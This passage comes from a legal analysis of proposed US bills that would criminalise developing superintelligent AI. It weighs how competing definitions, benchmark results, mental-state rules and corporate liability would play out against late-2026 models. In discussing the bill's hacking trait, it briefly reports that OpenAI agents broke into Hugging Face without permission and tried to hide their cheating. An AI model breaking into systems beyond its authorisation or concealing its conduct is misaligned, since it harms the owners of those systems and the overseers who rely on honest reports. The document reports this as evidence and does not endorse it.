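| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
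| New York RAISE Act | Training above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US defence act, fiscal 2026 | None for developers; AGI is a subject for study | None | In force; report due 31 January 2027 |

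## Which present-day systems each definition would cover

A regulator can apply a computing limit by reading the developer's training records, but applying a definition that compares AI with people requires testing the AI. The strongest public models of late 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 models, perform very differently from test to test. They are better than nearly any specialist at some tasks and worse than a competent employee at others.

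### Choices that come before the scores

A court would have to decide which people to compare the AI with, and existing research offers little help because researchers choose comparison groups to suit their own studies. They have compared AI with professional forecasters, the staff of a research group, and people answering easy questions on paper. If "human" meant the typical adult, a prosecutor would have to prove obvious facts in one domain after another, such as that most adults can't design a computer chip.

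Experts also disagree about which tasks to test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven domains, including chip design, finance and law. They think it is a mistake to choose domains by their share of the economy, so they left out government and real estate to focus on the work where they expect the best models to matter most. That makes sense for someone deciding which AI to buy, but in a trial the defence would object that the list leaves out much of what people do.

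Even within such a list, a model's results can be uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on that benchmark but did badly at software engineering. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar pattern in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, it trailed 164 to 167. The index ranks models against each other, so even a record score does not show how a model compares with people.

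The court would also have to decide whether one success is enough. It may be enough for a danger test, because a system that breaks into a bank's network once has shown that it can. A performance test seems to call for reliability as well, because a translator who gets every twentieth contract badly wrong is worse than one who gets them all right. However, the reported wording of S. 5493 does not mention reliability.

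A similar question is whether to allow tools when comparing a system with people. A model that can run code will rarely make a mistake in long division, but the same is true of a person with a calculator. The bills refer to AI systems, so a prosecutor could argue that any tools a company supplies with its model are part of the system. If so, it would be odd to compare that system with people who aren't allowed tools.

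To test whether an AI exceeds humans by a large margin, as some definitions require, testers need tasks that the AI cannot do, and they are running out of them. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so METR could not easily tell how much more it could do. A jury asked whether a system "greatly exceeds" humans would face the same difficulty.

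### A system tested in ten domains

Suppose a court settles on ten equally important domains. A system beats the best living expert in mathematics, programming, translation and general knowledge. It beats the median adult but not the best expert in law, accounting, medical diagnosis, forecasting and essay writing. It is worse than the median adult at interpreting cluttered pictures. The system therefore beats the median adult in nine domains and the best expert in four.

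| Wording | If "human" means the median adult | If "human" means the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of 3 September: match or exceed, broad range | Covered | Arguable |
| S. 5493, as reported: exceed, most domains or tasks | Covered | Not covered |
| S. 2938, performance condition only: match or exceed, most domains | Met | Not met |
| Bostrom, 2014: greatly exceed, virtually all domains | Arguable | Not covered |
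| Bostrom, 1998: much smarter, practically every field | Does not apply | Not covered |
| MIRI draft agreement: substantially smarter, all cognitive tasks | Not covered | Not covered |

Even if S. 5493 treated the system as superintelligent, it would also fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test for AGI because it interprets pictures poorly. The example does not show whether the UK bill would cover the system, since none of the ten domains tests whether it could overcome the police or the armed forces.

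Most changes to the list of domains would not alter the result against the median adult. To turn nine wins into a minority, the defence would have to split the interpretation of pictures into ten separate domains. The result against the best expert is easier to change. If the prosecution splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, and programming into writing code and repairing it, there are 13 domains. If the system wins every part of both subjects, it beats the best expert in seven of the 13, which is "most".

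### Mathematics and forecasting

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can surpass the best experts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that it is extremely hard for a computer to improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions to many practical problems, such as dividing up a network. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes the proof, which OpenAI also released in a form that a computer can check.

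Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. By that count, the model made progress on about 9% of them. The 91% failure rate would be a weak defence in court, because mathematicians had not solved the problems either. A better defence is that mathematics is only one domain. OpenAI could not rely on the model being unreleased under S. 5493, because the bill also bans development.

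The two versions of the Sanders–Casar definition would treat one forecasting result differently. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead was 20 points in spring 2025.

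If "human" means a professional forecaster, the bots match humans but do not exceed them, so forecasting would count towards superintelligence under the summary of 3 September but not under S. 5493. If "human" means a typical adult, forecasting would probably count under both, because the bots match people who forecast for a living. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten bots, so either way a prosecutor would have to show that the result applied to the system in the case.

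### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is at the other end of the scale, with 136 questions that most people find easy and three close variants of each, making 544 in all. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers kept only questions that at least one leading model had answered incorrectly in mid-2026 and that at least three out of four people had answered correctly. The people had pen and paper but no calculator or internet access, and the 18 models in the final test had no tools.

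On a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93.4%. The people averaged 90.8% on the 136 original questions. The selection of questions favoured people, which makes the models' scores impressive, although most of the models came out after the researchers had finished choosing.

Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter measure, the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The defence could argue that a system that cannot reliably count mugs does not exceed human ability.

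The people answered each question only once, so their score on the stricter measure is unknown. If a person had a 90.8% chance of being right on every attempt, and each attempt was independent, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be:

0.908^16 ≈ 0.21, or 21%

Real people would probably do better, because someone who has counted the mugs correctly once will usually do so again. But a court that demands reliability from the AI also needs to measure it in people, since it can't safely assume that they make no mistakes on easy questions.

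People did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematics and following rules, while the models did the reverse. Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Many of the errors were small, such as a count that was off by one. A definition whose list of domains includes many visual tasks would therefore help the defence, and one that includes a lot of calculation would help the prosecution.

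A system's score also depends on its settings. On questions about mathematics and rules, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on the strict measure when set to reason at length, but 55.1% on a low setting. The 3 September summary's phrase about easy modification covers this difference, because changing a setting is easy. If S. 5493 has no such phrase, the parties could argue about which setting represents the system.

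Some models also lost marks because Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures. This lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Counting refusals this way makes sense for a customer, who gets no answer either way, but a criminal court should probably treat them differently, because a model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it.

### Office work

Epoch tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The tasks required models to find background information and use tools, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to people. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

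In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task from Epoch's own work, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

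This is the best evidence for a developer who wants to show that its model does not exceed humans, because it is closest to the work people are paid to do. However, it comes from one small employer that hires skilled researchers. A model can fall short of Epoch's staff and still plan a research project better than the typical adult or office worker, so the tests would help the developer much less if the court compared the model with either of those groups.

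### Brockman's "AGI era"

Reports differ on what Greg Brockman said about GPT-6 Astra at its launch. Axios reported him saying only that it might qualify as AGI. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported him saying that AGI is here, and Insider Monkey ran a headline saying that OpenAI had declared an "AGI era".

At the same launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space. This is a more modest claim, because OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to outperform humans, and interns don't usually outperform their supervisors.

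OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores that support Brockman. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. But it averaged 65% on Epoch's work tasks in October, and much paid work is physical, so it had probably not met the Charter's definition.

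Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" describes the results well, since a model can solve open problems in mathematics and still miscount mugs. But a criminal court would have to rule that a system either is or is not AGI, which would mean deciding whether the system's strengths outweighed its gaps.

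Brockman's remark would not prove much under S. 5493 in any case, because a model can be AGI by some definitions without exceeding people.

### AI research at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on the precursor trait of automating or greatly accelerating AI research comes from METR. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmarks, staffing and computing.

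METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" its staff had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, which had several plausible explanations.

METR's main published estimate is that Anthropic's models' scores on the company's version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the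 Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

Whether the acceleration is "great" also depends on whether one measures how fast models improve or how much AI speeds up researchers. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if models are improving twice as fast, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

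Models improve because developers use more computing and because they find better methods. Suppose that each used to account for half of progress and that computing keeps growing at its old rate. To double overall progress, methods must then improve three times as fast:

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 2

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computer time for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and computer time does not change, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it therefore takes nine times as much labour:

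√9 = 3

Cotra assumes that methods are improving two to three times as fast, which implies four to nine times the labour. Because researchers use up the easy ideas first, the labour multiple has to keep rising to sustain the new pace, and Cotra roughly estimates that it is ten today. Anthropic's staff informally put the multiple at twelve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code written per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

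The bill refers to accelerating "the process of artificial intelligence research and development". The defence would argue that this means how fast the models improve, while the prosecution would argue that it means how fast the researchers work. A prosecutor could therefore describe the same events as a twofold or a tenfold acceleration.

They could also disagree about what caused the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing for experiments. If that extra computing is counted separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. A prosecutor might answer that the company bought the computing because AI had made it worth having.

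Writing a number into the law would not remove the difficulty, as Anthropic's safety policy shows. The policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of an August document, the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said the company had plausibly passed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

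In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks a later assessment shows that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold has been crossed. If it were a crime to exceed a threshold of 2, a jury that saw only an estimate of 1.9 and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 should acquit.

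Prosecutors would also depend on the company for evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump, with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and otherwise a steady pace. The scores of unreleased models make the acceleration clear, and only Anthropic can supply them.

### Would the bill outlaw AI already in use?

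Reason argues that S. 5493 would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories develop today, and bases this on the sponsors' own statements. Sanders and Casar have said that today's models can automate research, and they wrote in their September press release that the models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". The bill lists both abilities as precursor traits.

Prosecutors would still have to test a particular model, because a press release cannot prove what it can do. The press release could matter more in interpreting the bill, since some judges consult sponsors' statements when a word is unclear, although others give them little weight. A developer who argued that "automate" means running a laboratory without people would have to explain why the sponsors thought existing models already met the description.

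The hacking trait would be easier to prove than the research trait. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The agents' attempts to hide their cheating are also evidence that they can deceive humans. A company could reply that its public product has safeguards that block such behaviour, but the precursor ban also covers internal use.

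Reason is probably right about the precursor ban if the listed traits count automatically. If they don't, prosecutors would need to rely more on AI research and less on deception and hacking. Even if Reason is right about the ban, today's models would not necessarily be superintelligent under the bill.

If every leading general-purpose model has at least one precursor trait, the bill would ban the most capable products now on sale, however a court interpreted the word "superintelligence".

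The table applies the definitions to the strongest public models of early December 2026. The entry for the Sobel bill uses ControlAI's draft.

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2014: superintelligence | Not covered | Models do not greatly exceed people in nearly every field |
| OpenAI Charter: AGI | Arguable, but weak | Brockman's view against Epoch's work tests and the amount of physical work |
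| OpenAI, April 2026: superintelligence | Not covered | Models still fall short of skilled employees at some work |
| Morris and colleagues: competent AGI | Arguable | Depends on the tasks and on how reliable a model must be |
| Morris and colleagues: superintelligence | Not covered | Models do not outperform everyone across a wide range of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI | Arguable | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 in 2025; newer models need a new test |
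| S. 2938: superintelligence | Arguable | Depends on the comparator and on the meaning of "potentially" |
| Summary of 3 September: performance test | Clearly covered if "human" means a typical adult; otherwise arguable | A match across a broad range is enough |
| S. 5493: performance test | Arguable | Likely if "human" means a typical adult; unlikely if it means the best expert |
| S. 5493: danger test | Not covered | No public test shows an ability to destroy or disempower humanity |
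| S. 5493: precursor traits | Clearly covered if listed traits count automatically | One trait is enough, and hacking is the easiest to prove |
| Sobel bill: superintelligence | Arguable | High hacking scores do not show that a model could defeat defended government networks |
| MIRI draft agreement: superintelligence | Not covered | A system must be substantially smarter at all cognitive tasks |

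## What an accused developer must have done and known

Even if a model is superintelligent or has a banned precursor trait, a court can convict only people who did something the bill forbids, with the required state of mind. Thousands of people may have helped build the model, and most of them will know little about what it can do.

### The prohibited acts

The bill seems to forbid more acts involving systems with precursor traits than superintelligent ones. Stan describes a ban on building or deploying superintelligence, while Reason describes a precursor ban that also covers possession and funding. The difference may not matter much in practice, since a superintelligent system would almost certainly have at least one precursor trait.

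It can be hard to say when someone has "developed" a banned system. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and nobody has developed a superintelligent system until one exists. Laboratories save copies of a model at intervals during training, so investigators could later test those copies to estimate when an ability appeared.

The ban on possession covers people who build a system innocently, learn what it can do and keep it. Under the Model Penal Code, possession is a criminal act only if the person had enough time to get rid of the thing after becoming aware that they had it. Under that rule, a researcher with a downloaded model would have some time to delete it after learning that it had a banned trait.

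Prosecutors can already charge people who help others commit federal crimes, but the helper must know about the crime. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a man who took part in a drug deal was guilty of helping with an armed offence only if he knew in advance that an accomplice would have a gun. A separate offence of funding banned development could cover more people if it required only recklessness. An investor who knew of a serious risk that a laboratory's next model would have a banned trait, and funded it anyway, could then be guilty without being sure that the model would have the trait.

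Deployment includes internal use, so a company deploys a model when it lets its own engineers use it to write code. The manager who approves their access is an obvious defendant. An engineer who only types requests would argue that using a system is different from deploying it.

### Trying and failing

Sanders and Casar's summary applies the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. A charge of attempt would let prosecutors avoid having to prove that the system really is superintelligent, which is the hardest question. They would normally have to prove instead that the accused intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it. For example, someone who buys talcum powder from an undercover officer, believing it to be heroin, can be guilty of attempting to possess heroin.

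Some AI companies have made their intentions easy to prove. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped to start a company called Safe Superintelligence, whose stated aim is to build safe superintelligence. The following year Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs. If either company continued this work under a ban, prosecutors could charge it with attempt long before it built a superintelligence. The company might reply that it uses the word differently from the bill. That would be a poor defence if the company meant a more capable machine than the bill does, because a machine far better than the best people is also better than ordinary people.

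Recklessness is not normally enough to convict a developer of an attempt. Suppose two companies each knowingly take a 20% chance that a training run will cross the threshold, and only one company's model crosses it. If recklessness is enough for the completed offence, that company has committed it. The other company was just as reckless but neither developed superintelligence nor tried to, although it may still have broken the pause on large training runs.

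"Circumvent" could cover a company that did not intend to cross the threshold. For example, it might divide a general system into ten specialised ones, each lawful, and write a program that sends every question to the right one. The company would say it was complying with the law, but a prosecutor would say it had built a single superintelligent system made of ten parts.

### Must the accused know what the system can do?

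The 3 September summary specifies no mental state. If Congress passed a law in that form, the courts would probably require knowledge, as the Supreme Court did in *Staples*, the machine gun case. The Court stressed that many Americans own guns lawfully, so owning one does not put a person on notice of a likely crime. Many people also work on AI lawfully, so doing that work does not put a person on notice either.

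A prosecutor might compare superintelligence to a hand grenade instead. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of a man for possessing unregistered grenades without proof that he knew they were unregistered, reasoning that nobody would be surprised to learn that owning grenades is not innocent. But Freed knew they were grenades, so the case would not help a prosecutor convict developers who thought they had an ordinary chatbot.

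Reason reports that the criminal penalties in S. 5493 "reach reckless violations, not just intentional ones". If so, the bill would be easier to enforce than one that specified no mental state, because courts would have less reason to require proof of knowledge.

The accused's mental state must also concern the right facts. Developers always know that they are developing something, so a mental-state requirement that applied only to developing would protect nobody. *Rehaif v. United States* (2019) suggests that courts would also apply it to the system's abilities. Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa and lost his right to stay after his university dismissed him. He then fired two guns at a shooting range, and prosecutors charged him under a law that bars people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing guns. The penalty applied to anyone who "knowingly" violated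 that law. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the prosecution had to prove he knew both that he had a gun and that he was in the country unlawfully.

If courts read "recklessly" in S. 5493 the same way, prosecutors would have to prove that a developer was aware of a substantial risk that a model was superintelligent, but not that the developer knew it was.

*Rehaif* has hindered prosecutors less than it might have, because people usually know their own status. In *Greer v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court observed that a felon ordinarily knows he is a felon. But developers usually don't know whether a new model exceeds human performance in most domains until they have tested it, which may take months.

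### Knowing the scores but not the law

*McFadden v. United States* (2015) concerned a definition that, like those of superintelligence, relies on comparison. Federal law bans drugs "substantially similar" to ones already on its list, so that chemists cannot evade the ban by altering a molecule. Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine, and argued that he did not know the law treated them as banned drugs.

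The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could prove knowledge by showing that the seller knew the substance was illegal, even if he had no idea what it was. They could instead show that he knew which substance it was and what features made it similar to a banned drug, even if he had never heard of the law.

Both methods would work against an AI company. A chief executive whose lawyers say that a model is illegal under the act has the necessary knowledge, even without seeing any test results. So does a chief scientist who has seen the model outperform people in many domains but has never read the act.

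The harder case is a scientist who knows all the scores but honestly believes the model is lawful. Suppose the model outperforms the typical adult in 60 domains out of 100 and the best expert in 20. The scientist thinks "human" in the bill means the best expert, but the court decides it means the typical adult. This is a mistake about the law, which is rarely an excuse. Now suppose the scientist understands the law but wrongly believes the scores are too high because the test questions had leaked into the training data. This is a mistake about the facts, so the scientist does not know that the model exceeds human performance.

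*Rehaif* gives a defence lawyer only a weak argument for excusing the legal mistake too. Whether someone is in the country unlawfully is partly a question of law, but Rehaif was ignorant of his status under immigration law, which is separate from the gun law he was accused of breaking. The scientist has misread the law that creates the offence. A separate and stronger argument would be that the law is vague, because nobody could have known what "human" meant.

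### How much risk is reckless

In *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan illustrated recklessness with a commuter who is late for work, runs a red light and hits a pedestrian he had not seen. The commuter did not want to hit anyone or know that he would, but he knew that running the light was dangerous. The case concerned a 15-year minimum sentence for armed offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The Supreme Court ruled that a crime requiring only recklessness did not count as one of the three. Congress can punish recklessness severely, but courts may require it to say so clearly.

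*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) shows that the accused must be aware of the particular risk the offence concerns. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwelcome Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that the state also had to prove he was aware that others could regard his messages as threats and sent them anyway.

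Under S. 5493, the corresponding risk is that the system has the banned abilities. A developer who worries in general about AI destroying jobs, or even about human extinction, has not necessarily considered whether this model can speed up AI research. A developer can also be reckless while believing the model is perfectly safe, if they expect it to have a banned ability.

A recklessness standard would make prosecutions much easier, because AI companies tend to describe their models' abilities in terms of likelihood. For example, the private Anthropic document that Brinsa describes called a twofold acceleration plausible. That falls well short of proving knowledge, but it is good evidence that whoever wrote or read the document was aware of a substantial risk. Altman's 2025 remark that superintelligence was close would be similar evidence.

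The risk must also be unjustified, and no fixed percentage makes a risk unjustified. A surgeon may take a 10% risk of killing a patient who would otherwise die. If an AI company built something that Congress had banned outright, a court would be unlikely to accept as justification that the company had to keep up with China or that its model could cure diseases. A researcher who ran a suspect model on an isolated computer to learn how to detect the banned trait would have a better argument.

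### Employees, executives and the company

If the offense requires knowledge or recklessness, the prosecution has to prove each person's mental state separately. An engineer who only removes duplicate pages from the training data probably knows less about the finished model than a journalist who has tried it. The people at greatest risk are those who see the test results and those who decide what happens next.

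Executives can sometimes be guilty of a crime they didn't know about. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. He had told subordinates to fix the problem, but they had not. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An executive can escape liability under this rule by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

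Park was fined $250. Courts have since imposed short prison sentences under the rule. Two executives of an Iowa egg company, Austin and Peter DeCoster, got three months each after a salmonella outbreak, and a federal appeals court upheld their sentences in 2016. A court would probably not extend *Park* to an offence with a 20-year maximum unless Congress clearly told it to.

Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held companies criminally responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company is usually responsible even if the employee was junior or was disobeying orders.

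Some courts go further and add together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that if three employees each knew part of the relevant facts, the bank knew all of them. This reasoning could matter a great deal under a definition that refers to "most domains". One team might know that a model outperforms people in medicine and biology, another might know this about law and finance, and a third about engineering. The company would then know that its model outperforms people in most domains, even if nobody had combined the results. Other courts have been sceptical of this reasoning, so prosecutors could not rely on it everywhere.

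### An ability discovered three weeks late

Suppose that on 1 February a company's head of research warns the chief executive that the next training run has a one-in-five chance of producing a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. The chief executive believes the warning but orders the run, and the head of research carries it out. Training ends on 1 March, and the company's engineers start using the model that day. On 10 March an investor who has heard nothing about the risk pays the company $50 million to continue the work.

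On 22 March a tester discovers that the model can break into such networks, and tells the chief executive within the hour. The chief executive keeps the model running until 29 March to finish a product. Investigators later test the saved copies and find that the ability first appeared around 20 February. The table gives the date from which each party could be guilty if the ability is a banned precursor trait.

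| Accused | Knowledge required | Recklessness required | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 22 March, after a short time to shut the model down | About 20 February | About 20 February |
| Head of research | When told of the discovery, if still working on the model | About 20 February | About 20 February |
| Engineer who wrote training code and was told nothing | Never | Never | About 20 February |
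| Investor | Never | Never | 10 March |
| Company | 22 March, after a short time to shut the model down | About 20 February | About 20 February |

If the law requires knowledge, nobody commits an offence in the first three weeks after training. The chief executive commits one by keeping the model in use after the discovery, not by ordering the training run. If the executive had switched the model off on 22 March but kept a copy on a disk, the charge would have to be possession.

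If recklessness is enough, the warning of 1 February becomes the most important evidence. The chief executive took the risk that day, but the crime was not complete until the model gained the ability. The warning also counts against the head of research, who wrote it, because it proves knowledge of the risk. Without the warning or any other sign of trouble, neither of them would have been reckless before 22 March.

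Strict liability makes the date of discovery irrelevant. The engineer and the investor would be guilty even though neither could have known about the ability, and careful testing would be no defence. A knowledge requirement is also flawed, because it gives companies a reason not to examine their systems too closely.

Deliberate ignorance is not always a defense. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court explained that a person counts as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A one-in-five chance is probably too low. If the head of research had put the chance at nine in ten and the chief executive had then cancelled the tests, a jury could find that the chief executive knew.

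Deleting the model as soon as the tester called would also be risky for the chief executive. Under federal law, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill. Cutting off access, securing the files and calling the authorities would be wiser. The 3 September summary says that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that companies could keep such a model temporarily under supervision. It does not say that companies that report themselves would escape prosecution.

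### Twenty years in prison and the end of the company

The 3 September summary gives a maximum of 20 years for individuals without distinguishing deliberate from reckless violations. Cappelletti's phrase "in some cases" could mean that S. 5493 reserves the maximum for the worst violations. If it does not, someone who recklessly built a banned system could face 20 years even if it never hurt anybody, which is a very heavy sentence for recklessness. The federal maximum for involuntary manslaughter, which covers many careless killings, is eight years.

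The summary provides "the corporate death penalty" for companies. Banking law has a milder version. Since 1992, when a national bank is convicted of money laundering, the bank's regulator has had to hold a hearing on whether to revoke its charter. The regulator considers how much the senior officers knew and whether the bank had sensible rules against money laundering. The summary mentions no such factors.

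A conviction may also ruin a company before a court can overturn it. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms, with about 28,000 employees in the United States. In 2002 prosecutors charged it over the shredding of documents about Enron, an energy company that had collapsed. A jury convicted Andersen, and it gave up auditing public companies. In 2005, when Andersen had almost no business left, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury what mental state the crime required.

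Dissolving an AI company would not get rid of its AI. When a company closes, somebody normally sells its assets to pay its debts, and the model might be the most valuable asset. The authorities would have to seize or destroy the model before the sale.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In their summary, Sanders and Casar called the 20-year maximum "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Some nuclear offences do carry similar penalties, but the most obvious one does not.

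| Federal offence | Mental state | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowingly | 25 years to life |
| Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme | Wilfully taking part, or knowingly giving support | Up to 20 years |
| Handling weapons-usable nuclear material without a licence | Wilfully | Up to 10 years; up to life with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country |
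| Sanders–Casar bill | Recklessness is enough, according to Reason | Up to 20 years |

Someone who builds an atomic bomb in a garage faces at least 25 years in prison, so the sponsors' 20-year maximum is lighter than the penalty for the closest nuclear equivalent. The comparison is closer for people who help a foreign terrorist power. It is weakest for the pause on advanced AI, to which the summary applied the same maximum, because the pause resembles a licensing rule and the basic offence of handling nuclear material without a licence carries a maximum of 10 years.

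The nuclear laws in the table also require prosecutors to prove more than recklessness. A machinist who makes a metal part without knowing it is for a bomb has not knowingly taken part in developing one. If recklessness is enough under S. 5493, an engineer in a similar position could be guilty even if they only suspected what the finished system would be able to do.

Congress also limited the term "atomic weapon" to devices whose "principal purpose" is to be used as a weapon or to develop one, so a power station that produces plutonium as a by-product does not qualify. The performance test in S. 5493 has no purpose requirement, so an AI built only to help hospitals could still count as superintelligent.

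### Tennessee's chatbot bill

A Tennessee bill would go further than S. 5493 in one respect, by making the training of ordinary chatbots punishable by prison. Becky Massey, a Republican state senator, introduced SB 1493 on 18 December 2025. According to National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026), the bill made it a Class A felony to "knowingly train" AI to do certain things. Some, such as encouraging suicide, are obviously harmful. Others are to "simulate a human being", act as someone's companion and provide emotional support.

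A Class A felony in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison, so a developer could have faced a longer sentence there for a sympathetic chatbot than under the federal bill for a superintelligence.

A knowledge requirement would protect many developers in a superintelligence case, but the bill's would have protected hardly any chatbot developers, because companies design chatbots to talk like people. Under Tennessee law, people act knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is reasonably certain to cause a result. A company that trains a model to be friendly can be reasonably certain that the model will comfort lonely users, even if the company intended it for office work. National Law Review argues that developers cannot teach a model to hold a conversation without also teaching it to offer companionship and advice.

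A knowledge requirement would give more protection to developers whose customers alter their models. If a customer retrains an office assistant to act as a companion, the original developer has not knowingly trained it to do that. Under S. 5493, a developer who had been warned that customers were likely to add a banned trait might still risk being found reckless.

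## When a criminal definition is too vague to enforce

A developer on trial under S. 5493 could argue that the law is invalid because nobody can tell what it forbids. US courts call such a law void for vagueness. The rule comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds Congress through the Fifth Amendment and the states through the Fourteenth, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment. No court has ruled on S. 5493 or the other superintelligence bills, so any prediction about them has to rely on cases about other subjects, mostly loitering, guns and drugs.

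### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

California once required people who loitered or wandered the streets to identify themselves to the police, and a state court interpreted this to mean "credible and reliable" identification. Between March 1975 and January 1977, officers detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times under the law. Lawson sued, and in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the law was too vague.

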